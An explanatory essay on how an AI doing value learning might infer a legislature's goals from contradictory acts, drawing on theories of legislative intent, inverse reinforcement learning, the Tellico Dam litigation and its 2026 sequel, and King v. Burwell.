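# Inferring the goals of a legislature whose laws contradict its stated aims

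## Background: legislatures as principals, and what intent can mean

A principal is a person or body on whose behalf an agent acts. A client is the principal of a lawyer, and a legislature is the principal of the officials who carry out its laws. A legislature is a collective principal, meaning that it has many members who decide by a procedure such as voting. The members rarely tell their agents directly what they want. They pass statutes, adopt budgets and take votes, and the agents work out from these what the members want.

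Some of those agents now hand part of the work to AI systems. Suppose officials tell such a system to carry out the legislature's will on rivers. The river statute opens by declaring support for clean water, but its operative words, which create the actual duties, apply only to factories above a certain size. The latest budget pays for a canal that will pollute the state's largest river, and last spring a majority voted down a bill to stop it. These are all official acts of the same legislature. Lawyers have argued for well over a century about whether a single will lies behind such acts, and researchers who want machines to learn what people value face a version of the same problem.

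### How Congress instructs its agents

In the United States, a member of the House of Representatives or the Senate introduces a bill. It goes to a committee, which can hold hearings, rewrite the text and publish a report explaining it, or can let the bill die, as usually happens. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber may debate it, amend it and vote. Both chambers must pass the same text, so they negotiate any differences, sometimes in a conference committee with members from both. The president then signs or vetoes the bill, and two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. The committee reports, speeches and discarded drafts make up the legislative history. Congress does not enact this material, and judges still disagree about how much weight it deserves.

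An authorising statute creates an agency or programme and sets out what it must or may do. It often mentions a sum for the work, but officials generally need a separate law, called an appropriation, before they can spend anything. An appropriation lets the government spend money for a stated purpose, and the Constitution bars payments from the Treasury without one. Different committees usually write the two kinds of law. Some appropriations are permanent, but Congress passes many others each year in large bills that cover hundreds of programmes, so a member may vote for a bill while strongly opposing parts of it.

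The agency that receives the duties and the money is Congress's agent, though it also answers to the president. The agency is in turn a principal to its own staff, contractors and software. An AI tool in a benefits office may therefore be several steps removed from the legislature, following a manual that officials wrote to apply a regulation that the agency issued under a statute. Writing the regulation required interpreting the statute, and writing the manual required interpreting the regulation, so mistakes can occur at each step.

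Some of the looseness is deliberate. *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), a guide for Congress by Valerie Brannon, one of its research attorneys, notes that drafters may choose general words to cover situations they cannot foresee, or to leave the details to the agency that will enforce the law. Vague words can also result from compromise, and sometimes Congress did not think of the case. An AI that treated every gap as a hidden preference would misread most of these. Where Congress left the choice to the agency, there may be no hidden preference to find.

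### What intent can mean

A classroom puzzle that Brannon uses shows that "intent" can mean several things. A town council passes a rule that says "no vehicles in the park". Does it apply to bicycles, drones, an ambulance answering a call, or an old army truck that the town wants to mount as a war memorial? Someone who asks what the council intended might be asking about intended meaning, such as whether "vehicles" meant anything with wheels or only things with engines. They might also be asking about purpose, which is what the council hoped to achieve, perhaps quiet or the safety of children. Or they might be asking about expected application, which is what councillors thought the rule would keep out. If the rule is old enough, the councillors had never heard of drones and so had no expectations about them.

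The legal scholar James Landis separated intended meaning from purpose in 1930, and the philosopher Gerald MacCallum, in *Legislative Intent* (1966), explained why the difference matters. A legislator's plan can fail because people read the words differently from how he expected. It can also fail when people read the words as he expected and act accordingly, because he misjudged what the rule would do. An interpreter who always reads a statute so that it achieves its purpose rules out this kind of misjudgment. The legislator may be pleased with the result, but it comes from a rule he did not choose.

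Mac Callum lists seven questions that people confuse with one another when they ask about a single legislator's intent. One is what the legislator hoped the vote would do for his own career. Judges are unlikely to care about that, but it would be hard to separate from other motives in a machine that learned from votes alone, since a vote to please a donor looks just like a vote from conviction.

Expected application is easy to confuse with the other two senses. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 6 Scalia and Dworkin on Statutory Interpretation* (2012) includes an example from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that distinguishes them. Lawmakers ban the hunting of endangered species and do not expect the ban to cover minks, which they believe are not endangered. Dworkin held that if minks are in fact endangered, the ban covers them, because the lawmakers enacted a rule about endangered species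 and were merely mistaken about minks.

People can also intend things they did not specifically expect. Mac Callum imagines sending an assistant through an unfamiliar building to fetch all the ashtrays he can find. The assistant returns with none, on the ground that his employer had never thought of any of those particular ashtrays and so could not have intended him to bring them. That excuse is idiotic, but it would be just as bad to rip ashtrays off the walls or snatch them from people who were smoking. Such cases depend on whether the employer would have made an exception had he thought of it. An assistant who knows him can often tell, but a reader of statutes can tell less often, since the reader may be generations away from the people who passed them. Mac Callum insists that the guess will still be reasonable in some range of cases, which seems right, though he gives no way to measure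 how wide the range is.

Two theories of how to read statutes, textualism and purposivism, dominate American courts. Textualists hold that a statute means what its enacted words would convey to a reasonable reader in context. They study ordinary usage, grammar and the rest of the law, and many decline to use legislative history in most cases. Purposivists hold that judges should read a statute to advance the aim a reasonable legislature would have had in passing it. They also start from the text, but they ask what problem Congress was trying to solve and are more willing to look for the answer in committee reports. Judges of both schools use canons of construction, which are conventional rules for reading statutes, such as the presumption that Congress does not repeal an old law by implication.

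Brannon illustrates the contrast between textualism and purposivism with a 2006 Supreme Court case. Parents who had won a suit against a school district under a disability education law wanted the district to pay for the expert who had helped them. The law let courts award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Justice Alito, for the majority, held that the text was plain and did not cover expert fees. Justice Breyer, in dissent, would have awarded the money, because the legislative history said that costs included experts and because payment served the law's aim of good schooling for disabled children. He granted that his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it "legislatively the more likely". Both justices could say that they were serving Congress. Textualists and purposivists each construct an "objective" intent, textualists from how a reasonable speaker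 of English would use the words and purposivists from what a reasonable legislator would have intended. Neither has to discover what members actually had in mind, which is usually unknowable on the precise question before a court.

### Learning a goal from behaviour

Value learning means building an AI that infers its principal's goals from evidence instead of being given a complete list. Researchers try this because people are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a machine that pursues an incomplete list can do a lot of harm.

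One method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent supposedly wants them, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score. The inverse method begins with behaviour that somebody has observed and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The difficulty is that people do not always do what they want. They slip, they get tired, they misread the timetable. The standard remedy is to treat choice as noisy. If R(a) is the reward of an act a, the model makes the probability of that act proportional to

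exp(β × R(a))

and divides by the total for all the available acts, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks what it wants. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the agent almost always takes the best option.

Suppose a commuter mildly prefers cycling to the bus, with a reward of 2 for cycling and 1 for the bus. When β is 1, she cycles with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73 per cent. When β is 3, the probability is about 95 per cent.

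An observer has to infer her preference from her choices. Suppose he gives equal odds to her preferring cycling by one point and preferring the bus by one point, and assumes that β is 1. On Monday she cycles, which has a probability of 73 per cent if she prefers cycling and 27 per cent if she prefers the bus, so he now thinks it 73 per cent likely that she prefers cycling. On Tuesday she cycles again and his estimate rises to 88 per cent. On Wednesday she takes the bus and it falls back to 73. The method handles conflicting acts by weighing them against each other. But the result depends on the β he assumed. If he had set it at 3, Monday alone would have taken him to 95 per cent. In this model her choices determine only β multiplied by the gap between the rewards, so he may be unable to tell a steady person with a mild preference from an erratic one with a strong preference.

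All of this takes for granted that there is one commuter.

### Whether a legislature has a mind to read

Max Radin, a law professor, argued in 1930 that in the case of a legislature there is no such person. As Mac Callum quotes him, a legislature "certainly has no intention whatever" in connection with words that two or three people drafted, that a considerable number of members rejected, and that many of the approving majority understood in different ways. Radin thought genuine legislative intent a rare thing at best. He added that the records of the proceedings could not reveal it anyway. In the terms of the formula, his complaint is that R is missing. Congress has 535 voting members, each with preferences, and the rule for passing a bill does not turn them into one set. (Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist, later pressed the point with results from the mathematics of voting.)

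Landis replied at once that legislatures ordinarily do have intentions and that the record shows them. A generation later, Mac Callum found that the two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Nearly everyone on either side would grant that a legislature intends something if every member of the majority that passed the bill intended it. They disagreed about how often that happens. Some sceptics had not shown that it is rare, because legislators who disagree about whether "furniture" includes linoleum may still agree that it includes chairs.

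The harder part of the objection remains. Constitutions and chamber rules define what counts as enacting a statute, but Mac Callum could find no legislature that had tried to define in general what counts as intending something by one, beyond putting statements of intent into the statutes themselves. More data will not supply the missing rule. Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, makes this point in response to a survey of 137 congressional staff who draft legislation. The staff said that committee reports matter at least as much as the statutory text in shaping how members understand a bill. Manning answers that even if this is so, members still chose to vote for the text and not the report, and no survey can establish which of those facts should count as Congress's decision. He also points out that purposivists share this doubt about collective intent, although people now associate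 it with textualism.

Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several responses to Radin, and an AI would need different evidence under each. Tan (2024), in *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent*, holds that the legislature's intent is whatever a large enough share of its members intended, so the evidence is votes and the speeches of those who steered the bill. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, treat the legislature as an agent distinct from its members, with commitments that outlast any one session. On their account, the intention behind a statute depends on how the statute fits the legislature's other commitments, and it can differ from what any individual member thinks. An AI that followed this account would read the whole body of law before reading any speeches.

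In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, Doerfler (2017) abandons the idea that Congress has a real collective intent beyond the intent to enact the text. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit because its members have agreed to leave such matters to its general counsel, even if most of them have never heard of the suit. Members of Congress have made no such agreement about a bill's sponsors. He proposes that readers pretend the statute had a single author and rely only on information that both members and the public could be expected to have.

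These proposals can lead to different conclusions about the same law, especially when a legislature's acts conflict. Sometimes a statute conflicts with spending decisions. In the 1970s, Congress kept voting money for the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, even though the dam threatened to wipe out the snail darter, a small fish protected by statute. A law's wording can also conflict with its overall plan. In *King v. Burwell*, decided in 2015, the Supreme Court considered a phrase in the 2010 health insurance law that seemed to withhold subsidies the rest of the scheme needed. Votes on the same bill can conflict too. In 1956, the House added the Powell Amendment, a measure against segregation, to a school construction bill and then defeated the bill. In the fights over the federal debt limit, the conflict is between laws, because Congress has fixed the taxes, ordered the spending, and capped the borrowing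 needed to cover the difference.

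## The Tellico Dam: a protection law against the budget

In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building a dam on the Little Tennessee River. The Tellico project would turn the last stretch of the river into a lake more than 30 miles long. Young people were leaving the district, and TVA promised flood control, boating, new industry on the shore and enough extra electricity to heat 20,000 homes. Congress voted money for the project every year.

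In August 1973, when the project was about half complete, David Etnier, a fish biologist at the University of Tennessee, found an unknown species of perch in the river. The snail darter was three inches long, ate snails, and lived in fast water over clean gravel that a reservoir would cover with silt. TVA later searched more than 60 other rivers and streams without finding another population.

Four months after the discovery, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act. Section 7 required every federal agency to "insure that actions authorized, funded, or carried out by them do not jeopardize" a listed species or destroy habitat that the Secretary of the Interior had designated as critical. The secretary listed the snail darter in October 1975 and designated its stretch of river as critical habitat the following year.

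### What the budget committees wrote

Congress went on paying for the dam. The appropriations committees knew about the snail darter, as Chief Justice Warren Burger recounted in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill* (1978). In 1976 the Senate committee wrote that it did not view the Act as prohibiting completion at such an advanced stage, and it directed TVA to finish promptly. In 1977, after an appeals court had halted the dam, the same committee wrote that if the Act did block such projects, Congress should fund them, "the Endangered Species Act notwithstanding". Both the House and Senate committees also recommended $2 million to relocate the snail darter and other species that posed similar problems. Each year both chambers passed the spending bill and the president signed it.

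Much of what the committees knew came from TVA. Its officials testified that the Act did not apply to a project more than half finished when the law took effect, and that their attempts to establish the snail darter in the nearby Hiwassee River were going well. The Secretary of the Interior was unconvinced about the move, pointing out that the fish had always been able to reach the Hiwassee but had never lived there. TVA, an agent with an interest in finishing the dam, thus supplied the testimony behind the statements it later offered to the courts as proof of what its principal, Congress, wanted. Any agent, human or machine, that briefs its principal can produce such evidence without lying.

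Local opponents sued in February 1976. The trial judge agreed that the dam would probably wipe out the fish but refused to stop the project. It was about 80 per cent complete, and he found that stopping it would waste $53 million of the $78 million already spent. He did not believe Congress had meant for courts to halt a finished dam if someone discovered a rare fish the day before the gates closed. The appeals court reversed his decision, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal six to three in June 1978.

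### The majority's reasoning

Burger began with the words of section 7, which applied because closing the dam's gates was an action that TVA would carry out. He found no exception for projects already under way, and he noted that Congress had written a few narrow hardship exemptions into the Act, none of them for federal agencies. The text was enough to decide what the Act required. He said in a footnote that he examined the legislative history only to answer the dissent's claim that Congress could not have wanted such a result.

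Burger found unusually good evidence of what Congress intended in the law's legislative history. A 1966 law had required agencies to protect species only "insofar as is practicable and consistent with the[ir] primary purposes", and nearly every bill introduced in 1973 contained a similar qualification. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, warned a House committee that such wording would let agencies put their other work first every time. The Senate passed a version that still required only "practicable" programmes, but the House passed one with no qualification, and the conference committee took the House's wording. Representative John Dingell, who managed the bill in the House, then told members that the Air Force, for example, would have to change its bombing practice on the Texas coast if the bombing threatened whooping cranes. Burger concluded that Congress had meant to stop extinctions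 "whatever the cost".

Burger admitted that nobody in 1973 had discussed a nearly finished dam. In MacCallum's example, an assistant sent to collect ashtrays faces the same gap between what his employer intended and what the employer had specifically thought of. Burger declined to guess what Congress would have done had it foreseen Tellico, but he added that its many expressions of alarm about extinction suggested what it would have decided.

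TVA also argued that Congress had implicitly repealed section 7 for this one project by paying for the dam after learning about the fish. The Supreme Court applied the presumption against implied repeal, under which a later law displaces an earlier one only if Congress's intention to repeal is "clear and manifest" or if it is impossible to obey both.

The majority thought this presumption strongest when the later law is an appropriation. A member who votes for a spending bill may assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully. Otherwise, the member would have to check the legal background of every programme in the bill for statutes that the funding might repeal without saying so. That would be unreasonable in a case like Tellico, where the appropriation acts gave TVA a lump sum without naming the dam. A member could learn that the money covered Tellico only by studying the committee's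 papers.

The chambers had also adopted rules to spare members this work. House Rule XXI(2) barred any provision in a general appropriation bill that changed existing law, and the Senate had a similar rule. The House rule allowed money for public works already in progress, even without prior authorisation. A member who knew the rule could therefore take the Tellico money as an ordinary payment for continuing work. Burger wrote that finding a repeal in the appropriation would require the Court to assume that Congress had used a procedure its own rules forbade.

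He gave the committee reports little weight because the appropriations committees had no jurisdiction over endangered species and nothing showed that Congress as a whole knew of their view. He also argued that a court could give effect to both laws. TVA had told the committees that moving the fish was working, and the $2 million for relocation suggested that the committees expected to keep both the dam and the darter.

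This last step is the weakest. A few paragraphs later Burger found an "irreconcilable conflict" between operating the dam and section 7. The two statements are formally consistent, because an agency can obey a protection law and leave an appropriation partly unspent. But the conflict was already plain by 1977, when the committees knew of the appeals court's decision and recommended the full amount. The majority's argument about that year depends on the rule about how Congress repeals laws, and the idea that members saw no conflict adds little support.

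The majority's use of committee papers is also odd. It refused to set a price on the snail darter because Congress had declared the value of endangered species "incalculable", but that word comes from a 1973 House committee report and Congress never enacted it. The majority therefore credited Congress with one committee's language while dismissing another's as the personal views of a few members. This difference in treatment can be defended, since the 1973 committee had jurisdiction over the subject and was explaining a bill the House was about to consider, whereas the appropriations committees were commenting on another committee's law. Burger needed to defend the distinction but did so only briefly.

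### The dissents

Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, thought the majority had reached an absurd result that the words did not require. He read "actions" to mean those an agency is still deciding whether to authorise, fund or carry out. He thought TVA no longer had a real decision to make, because all that remained was to close the dam's gates and finish some roads and bridges. His reading also fitted another canon, the presumption that new laws do not apply to what people have already done. Courts had applied a 1969 environmental law that way, excusing projects that were nearly finished when it took effect. Burger replied that the 1969 law only made agencies study the consequences of their plans, which is pointless once the plans are complete, whereas section 7 forbade a result.

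Powell pressed the majority on how far its reading of section 7 would reach. At oral argument Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer for the dam's opponents, had conceded that the section would apply to the Grand Coulee Dam, which had been running for decades, if an endangered species turned up there. Powell argued that if members of Congress had understood that a newly discovered water spider could put any federal installation at risk, there would have been hearings and a furious debate. He took the lack of such debate in 1973 as evidence that no one had intended the law to reach that far.

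Powell was most persuasive on the spending record. Over three years, committees of both chambers had taken testimony on this exact conflict and addressed it in reports, and Congress had voted the money each time. That is stronger evidence than a legislator's stray remark about an old law, which courts are right to ignore, or an unexplained appropriation, which proves little. Powell refused to assume that members were unaware of reports written to inform them. He also noted that the agencies in charge of the Act had proposed a regulation in 1977 to avoid wasting projects already well under way, and had withdrawn that wording only after the appeals court ruled.

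Powell wrote that the Court would have had to enforce the result, however foolish, if the Act's text and history had clearly required it. Where they allowed more than one reading, he thought judges should choose the one that showed "some modicum of common sense". He had "little doubt" that Congress would amend the Act, and he expected few members to defend wasting at least $53 million on a dam standing before an empty reservoir.

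Justice William Rehnquist, in a separate dissent, proposed a way to decide the case without settling what Congress meant. Judges deciding whether to issue an injunction draw on a tradition called equity, which lets them weigh the harm it would do. In 1944 the Court had allowed a judge to refuse an injunction even though the wartime price-control law at issue said one "shall be granted" against violators. The Endangered Species Act merely gave courts jurisdiction to enforce it. Rehnquist therefore thought the trial judge could find a violation and still let TVA finish the dam, especially when the evidence of Congress's purpose conflicted. This approach has some appeal for an agent unsure of its instructions, because it separates what the principal commanded from how drastically the agent should act on it. The majority objected that Congress had already ranked the species above the dam, so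 a judge who weighed them again would be replacing that ranking with his own.

### Congress answers, several times

The Senate responded within weeks, passing amendments to the Act on 19 July 1978 by 94 votes to 3. The House passed a similar but separate bill on 14 October by 384 to 12. The chambers then reconciled the two bills, and the president signed the compromise in November. Dingle takes both vote counts from the Congressional Record in *The Flooding of an American Canaan*, a detailed history from 1981.

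Those majorities kept the prohibition that the Court had enforced. Only about a quarter of the Senate supported Senator John Stennis's proposal to restore the old words "insofar as is practicable" to section 7, which would have removed most of the section's force. Congress instead created an Endangered Species Committee that could exempt particular projects. Its members were six senior federal officials and a presidential appointee from each affected state. The committee could grant an exemption with five votes if the project had no reasonable alternative and its benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives that would save the species. The project also had to be in the public interest and have regional or national significance.

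Congress declined to exempt Tellico outright but gave it special treatment. *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act* (1979), an unsigned comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, explains that Congress sent the dam straight to the committee and did not require the usual preliminary review or a showing of significance. If the committee failed to decide within 90 days, the dam would be exempt automatically.

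On 23 January 1979 all seven members voted to refuse the exemption, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). Their reason was mainly economic. TVA had itself by then described a plan to develop the valley around a free-flowing river, and the committee's staff found its costs and benefits comparable to the reservoir's. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, who proposed the refusal, said that the dam's benefits would not cover even the cost of finishing it. So we can infer little from the vote about how much the members cared about the fish. A committee that thought the snail darter worthless could still have concluded that the benefits of the dam did not "clearly outweigh" those of the alternative.

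Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, who had helped write the 1978 compromise, was furious and introduced a bill to abolish the committee and exempt the dam. The comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter* predicted that Baker would find little support, because members were tired of the fight and thought the compromise was fair. The prediction proved wrong within about eight months. Representative John Duncan, also from Tennessee, attached a rider (an unrelated provision) to the House's annual energy and water spending bill. The rider authorised TVA to complete Tellico despite the Endangered Species Act or any other law.

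The Senate voted on 17 July to strike the rider. *Endangered Species* (1979), part of a scorecard by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, gives the result as 53 to 45 in its text but tallies 52 in favour, 45 against and 2 not voting. That tally covers only 99 of the 100 senators, and one more vote in favour would complete it, so 53 to 45 is almost certainly correct. On 10 September the Senate reconsidered the matter and accepted the House's language by 48 votes to 44, according to the League.

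The dam's side had gained only three votes since July, while its opponents had lost nine. Those totals suggest that absences account for more of the change than senators switching sides. The question had also changed, from whether to remove a provision to whether to give way to the House on one. President Jimmy Carter opposed the exemption but signed the bill on 25 September. Dingle suggests that, with an election approaching, the president may have chosen not to veto the bill in return for the renewal of the Endangered Species Act. TVA closed the gates in November. The snail darter survived elsewhere, and the government removed it from the endangered list in 2022.

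### Which evidence would have predicted what

Suppose three advisers had tried to forecast whether the dam would open. One studied only the enacted text, one relied on the Act's purpose, and one looked at the dam's funding.

The adviser who relied on section 7 would have correctly predicted the Court's decision in June 1978, while the one who relied on the funding would have been wrong. The law's purpose did not point to a single outcome, because Burger and Powell both claimed to be serving it. Burger inferred that purpose from what the drafters had said and what they had struck out, and Powell from what he thought a sensible legislature would tolerate. A court decision is also a poor test of what members want, because it settles what the law is but not whether Congress likes it.

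The 1978 amendments were a better test. The most accurate forecast would have come from a moderate account of purpose, in which Congress wanted strong protection with some way out for hard cases. Anyone who took "whatever the cost" at face value would not have expected 94 senators to vote for exemptions, and an adviser who trusted the spending record would have wrongly expected Congress to exempt the Tellico Dam at once.

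By January 1979 the law's text included a new standard, and anyone who had compared it with the economics of the dam could have predicted the committee's refusal. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reported that neither the dam nor any of the alternatives was based on current estimates of costs and benefits. TVA was still using projections from 1968, although the cost of the project had more than doubled. The money adviser was wrong in January and again in July, when the Senate voted to strike the rider. In September the rider became law, which made the money adviser right, and the text adviser was also right from then on because the text now included the rider.

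So a reader who follows the text can be right about the law on every date and still fail to predict the next change. Textualists would not mind, because they do not offer their method as a forecast, but this failure would matter to an AI that had to plan several years ahead for a legislature.

The spending record deserves more credit than the majority gave it, but only as evidence that Congress wanted the dam finished. Congress had paid for Tellico for more than a decade. The appropriations committees had also claimed that the Act was never meant to halt projects so far along, but Congress did not adopt that view. When it amended section 7 again in 1979, it softened the wording, so that agencies had to ensure their actions were "not likely to jeopardize" a species. Yet the conference report on that bill, as Dingle points out, accepted the Court's holding that the prohibition applies whatever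 a project's stage of completion. Powell's forecast was also only partly right. Congress did amend the Act and rescue the dam, but it left in place the reading of section 7 that he thought no one had intended.

### Whether a chamber's rules can rank its acts

Much of the argument in *Hill* was about which official documents should count. Victoria Nourse, a Georgetown law professor who had worked as a Senate lawyer, proposed a general method for deciding this in a 2012 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. Congress decides in stages, under its own rules, and she argued that readers who do not know those rules will misjudge what each document is evidence of. A comment on a draft loses most of its value as evidence once a later vote replaces the draft's wording. Statements by members who lost a vote are poor evidence of what the winners enacted. Conference committees may settle differences between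 the chambers, but the rules forbid them to rewrite text on which both already agree. Readers should therefore hesitate to read a major policy change into a phrase that the conferees revised.

The evidence in *Hill* looks more orderly from this point of view. Senator John Tunney, who managed the bill in the Senate, said during the debate that an agency could go ahead with a road if it thought that necessary, and Powell relied on the remark. But Tunney was discussing a version in which section 7 still contained the word "practicable", and the conferees later dropped that version for the House's wording. Their choice came after his remark and concerned the exact words in dispute, so it should count for more. Rule XXI(2) likewise gives a reason to treat the appropriations as payments and not as repeals. The method is attractive for a machine because it uses the rulebook and a record of what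 happened in what order, and doesn't require guessing what several hundred people were thinking.

The main reply is that these are only internal rules. Each chamber can change or waive them, members often do not know them well, and courts do not strike down a statute because the House broke its own procedure in passing it. Tellico is the best example. Duncan's rider changed existing law in a general appropriation bill, which Rule XXI(2) prohibited. The rule is enforced only if a member objects at the right moment, and according to the League of Conservation Voters, the language had slipped into the House bill without discussion. The rider still became law. Manning's objection to the survey of congressional staff also applies here, since facts about procedure cannot by themselves establish that procedure should decide what a statute means.

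Nourse's approach is still useful for interpreting unclear spending laws, but it cannot stop a majority from expressly overriding an earlier law. The rider expressly displaced the Endangered Species Act, so no reader needed a rule about committee jurisdiction to understand it. The earlier appropriations did not expressly displace anything, so the rule helps show what members would reasonably have thought they were voting for.

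### The committee's return in 2026

The Endangered Species Committee, which critics nicknamed the "God Squad" for its power over the fate of species, rarely met again. On 31 March 2026 it exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, which the government now calls the Gulf of America. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had requested the exemption on national security grounds, arguing that lawsuits by environmental groups could hold back oil production while the United States was at war with Iran (Brown, 2026, *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling*, Associated Press). The species most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and numbers about 50.

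Accounts of the decision differ on whether it was the first exemption ever. Grauberger, in *Endangered Species Committee Issues Order Exempting Gulf Oil and Gas Activities*, wrote that the committee had voted unanimously to exempt the Gulf activities "for the first time in the 53 years" since the Act became law. That is literally true of the Gulf, but a hurried reader would wrongly take it to mean that the committee had never exempted anything before.

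On the day it refused Tellico in 1979, the committee unanimously exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, on condition that the builders release water and pay $7.5 million into a fund for the whooping crane's habitat. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) counts a second exemption in 1992, for logging in the habitat of the northern spotted owl in Oregon. Brown notes that the request for it was later withdrawn. The Gulf exemption was therefore the third, and the first on national security grounds. The committee had never before met under the national security provision, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*.

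That provision, section 7(j), sets a very different standard from the one the committee applied to Tellico. "Notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, the committee "shall grant" an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. In its order, published in the Federal Register as *Endangered Species Committee* (2026), the committee read these words literally. It concluded that the usual application process and the comparison with alternatives did not apply, so its members had nothing to weigh. The order still kept in force the protective measures already in the government's drilling programme.

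This exemption may not fit the plan of the 1978 amendments. Congress had set up a demanding procedure for exempting particular projects, but this exemption covers a whole region's oil and gas programme, including new leases issued through 2029. The Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether the normal procedure still applies when there is a national security finding, and notes that oil companies had been producing under the existing protections. Environmental groups go further in a complaint filed by the legal organisation Earthjustice, arguing that Hegseth showed no irreconcilable conflict between drilling and the Act, only the possibility that a court might some day order a halt.

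The exemption soon affected other cases. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed as moot a challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of how Gulf drilling affects protected species (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’ ruling*). Challenges to the exemption itself went to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, which was chosen over one in Washington by random draw. The Natural Resources Defense Council and other conservation groups asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation to undo the draw, but it refused on 5 June (*Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration of Consolidation Order*).

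## King v. Burwell: a statute's words against its plan

The Tellico case involved a conflict between a statute and years of later spending, whereas the conflict in *King v. Burwell* was within a single law, the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act of 2010. One phrase in the Act seemed to disable much of the rest of it in most of the country.

The Act directed each state to establish an exchange, a marketplace where people could compare and buy health insurance. If a state declined, the federal government had to set up "such Exchange" there. A separate part of the Act, now section 36B of the tax code, gave tax credits to households with incomes between one and four times the federal poverty line. But it tied those credits to insurance bought through "an Exchange established by the State". By 2015 only 16 states and the District of Columbia had built their own exchanges. The Internal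 Revenue Service (IRS) had issued a rule in 2012 that allowed credits in the other 34 states as well.

Four residents of Virginia, which had a federal exchange, sued to get rid of the credits. They did not want insurance, and the Act excused people from buying it if it would cost more than 8 per cent of their income. The credits brought their cost below that limit, so they had to buy insurance or pay a penalty. For example, a man who earns $30,000 is exempt if his cheapest plan costs $4,000, because 8 per cent of his income is $2,400. A $2,000 credit lowers his cost to $2,000, and he loses the exemption.

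The same arithmetic made the case important to people who did want insurance. The Act barred insurers from turning away the sick or charging them more. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *King v. Burwell* (2015) that when several states tried such rules alone in the 1990s, healthy people waited until they fell ill to buy a policy. Premiums rose, which drove away more healthy customers, and insurers left the market. In Washington State, 17 of 19 private insurers left within six years. Massachusetts escaped this "death spiral" in 2006 by also requiring people to buy insurance and giving them credits to help them afford it, and Congress copied the combination.

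Without the credits, the duty to buy insurance would have largely disappeared too, since about 87 per cent of customers on the federal exchanges received credits in 2014 and nearly all of them would have become exempt. One study predicted that premiums in states with federal exchanges would rise by 47 per cent and enrolment would fall by 70 per cent. Another predicted changes of 35 and 69 per cent.

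### Ambiguity in context, then the plan

On 25 June 2015 the Court ruled six to three that the credits were available in every state. Courts at that time usually deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, first declined to defer to the IRS. He thought that if Congress had wanted tax officials to settle a question of health policy worth billions of dollars a year, it would have said so.

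Roberts then considered whether the phrase was ambiguous. The words "such Exchange" suggested that a federal exchange was the same thing as the state exchange it replaced. The Act also required exchanges to offer plans to "qualified individuals", and defined these as people living in the state "that established the Exchange". Read literally, this definition left a federal exchange with no qualified customers. Other provisions required every exchange to publicise the credits, to offer a calculator showing prices after the credit, and to report credit payments to the Treasury. He concluded that the phrase could mean only state exchanges or, for the purposes of the credits, both kinds.

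Chief Justice Roberts chose the one of two possible meanings that fitted the Act's plan. Congress had applied the rules on insurers in every state, and those rules worked only alongside the tax credits and the duty to buy insurance. He found it "implausible" that Congress had meant to set off death spirals in any state that declined to build an exchange. He also doubted that Congress would have put so important a limit in a sub-subsection on how to calculate the credit rather than in the definition of who qualified for it.

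Roberts admitted that the challengers' arguments about plain meaning were "strong" and that he was departing from "the most natural reading" of the phrase. This points to the weakest part of his opinion, the finding that the phrase was ambiguous. He treated ambiguity as something a court must establish before it considers the Act's plan. Yet his evidence of ambiguity mostly showed that the natural reading would leave other provisions with little effect, which is already an argument about how Congress meant the Act to work. A reader who didn't know about death spirals would probably not have called the phrase ambiguous.

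Justice Elena Kagan had made a simpler case for context at oral argument, with an example about her law clerks. She asks Will to write a memo and Elizabeth to edit Will's memo, and she tells Amanda to write "such memo" if Will is too busy. If Amanda ends up writing it, Elizabeth should obviously still edit it. Justice Samuel Alito replied that if he liked the memo and asked who wrote it, nobody would answer "Will". Both were right, because Kagan was asking what the instruction required of Elizabeth and Alito was asking what the words "Will's memo" describe.

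### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Alito, thought the Court should hardly have needed to hear the case, because the federal official who set up the missing exchanges was obviously not a state. The strongest arguments in his dissent, which Tax Notes published with the majority opinion as *Supreme Court Upholds Validity of Healthcare Tax Credit Regs* (2015), concern the details of the text. Under the majority's reading, the words "by the State" had no effect, yet the Act used the full phrase seven times in connection with the credits. Elsewhere it referred simply to an "Exchange", which suggested that the drafters saw a difference. They also knew how to treat one kind of exchange as another. They had written that a territory with its own exchange "shall be treated as a State" for certain purposes, but they wrote nothing similar for federal exchanges.

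Scalia had answers to the provisions that Roberts found awkward. He said a federal exchange's calculator could tell customers that their credit was zero. To explain the missing "qualified individuals", he imagined a university reminding all professors to consider graduate students' interests when setting office hours. Some professors teach only undergraduates, but nobody would infer that "graduate students" must include undergraduates. He thought such mismatches in a 900-page law showed "only oddity, not ambiguity".

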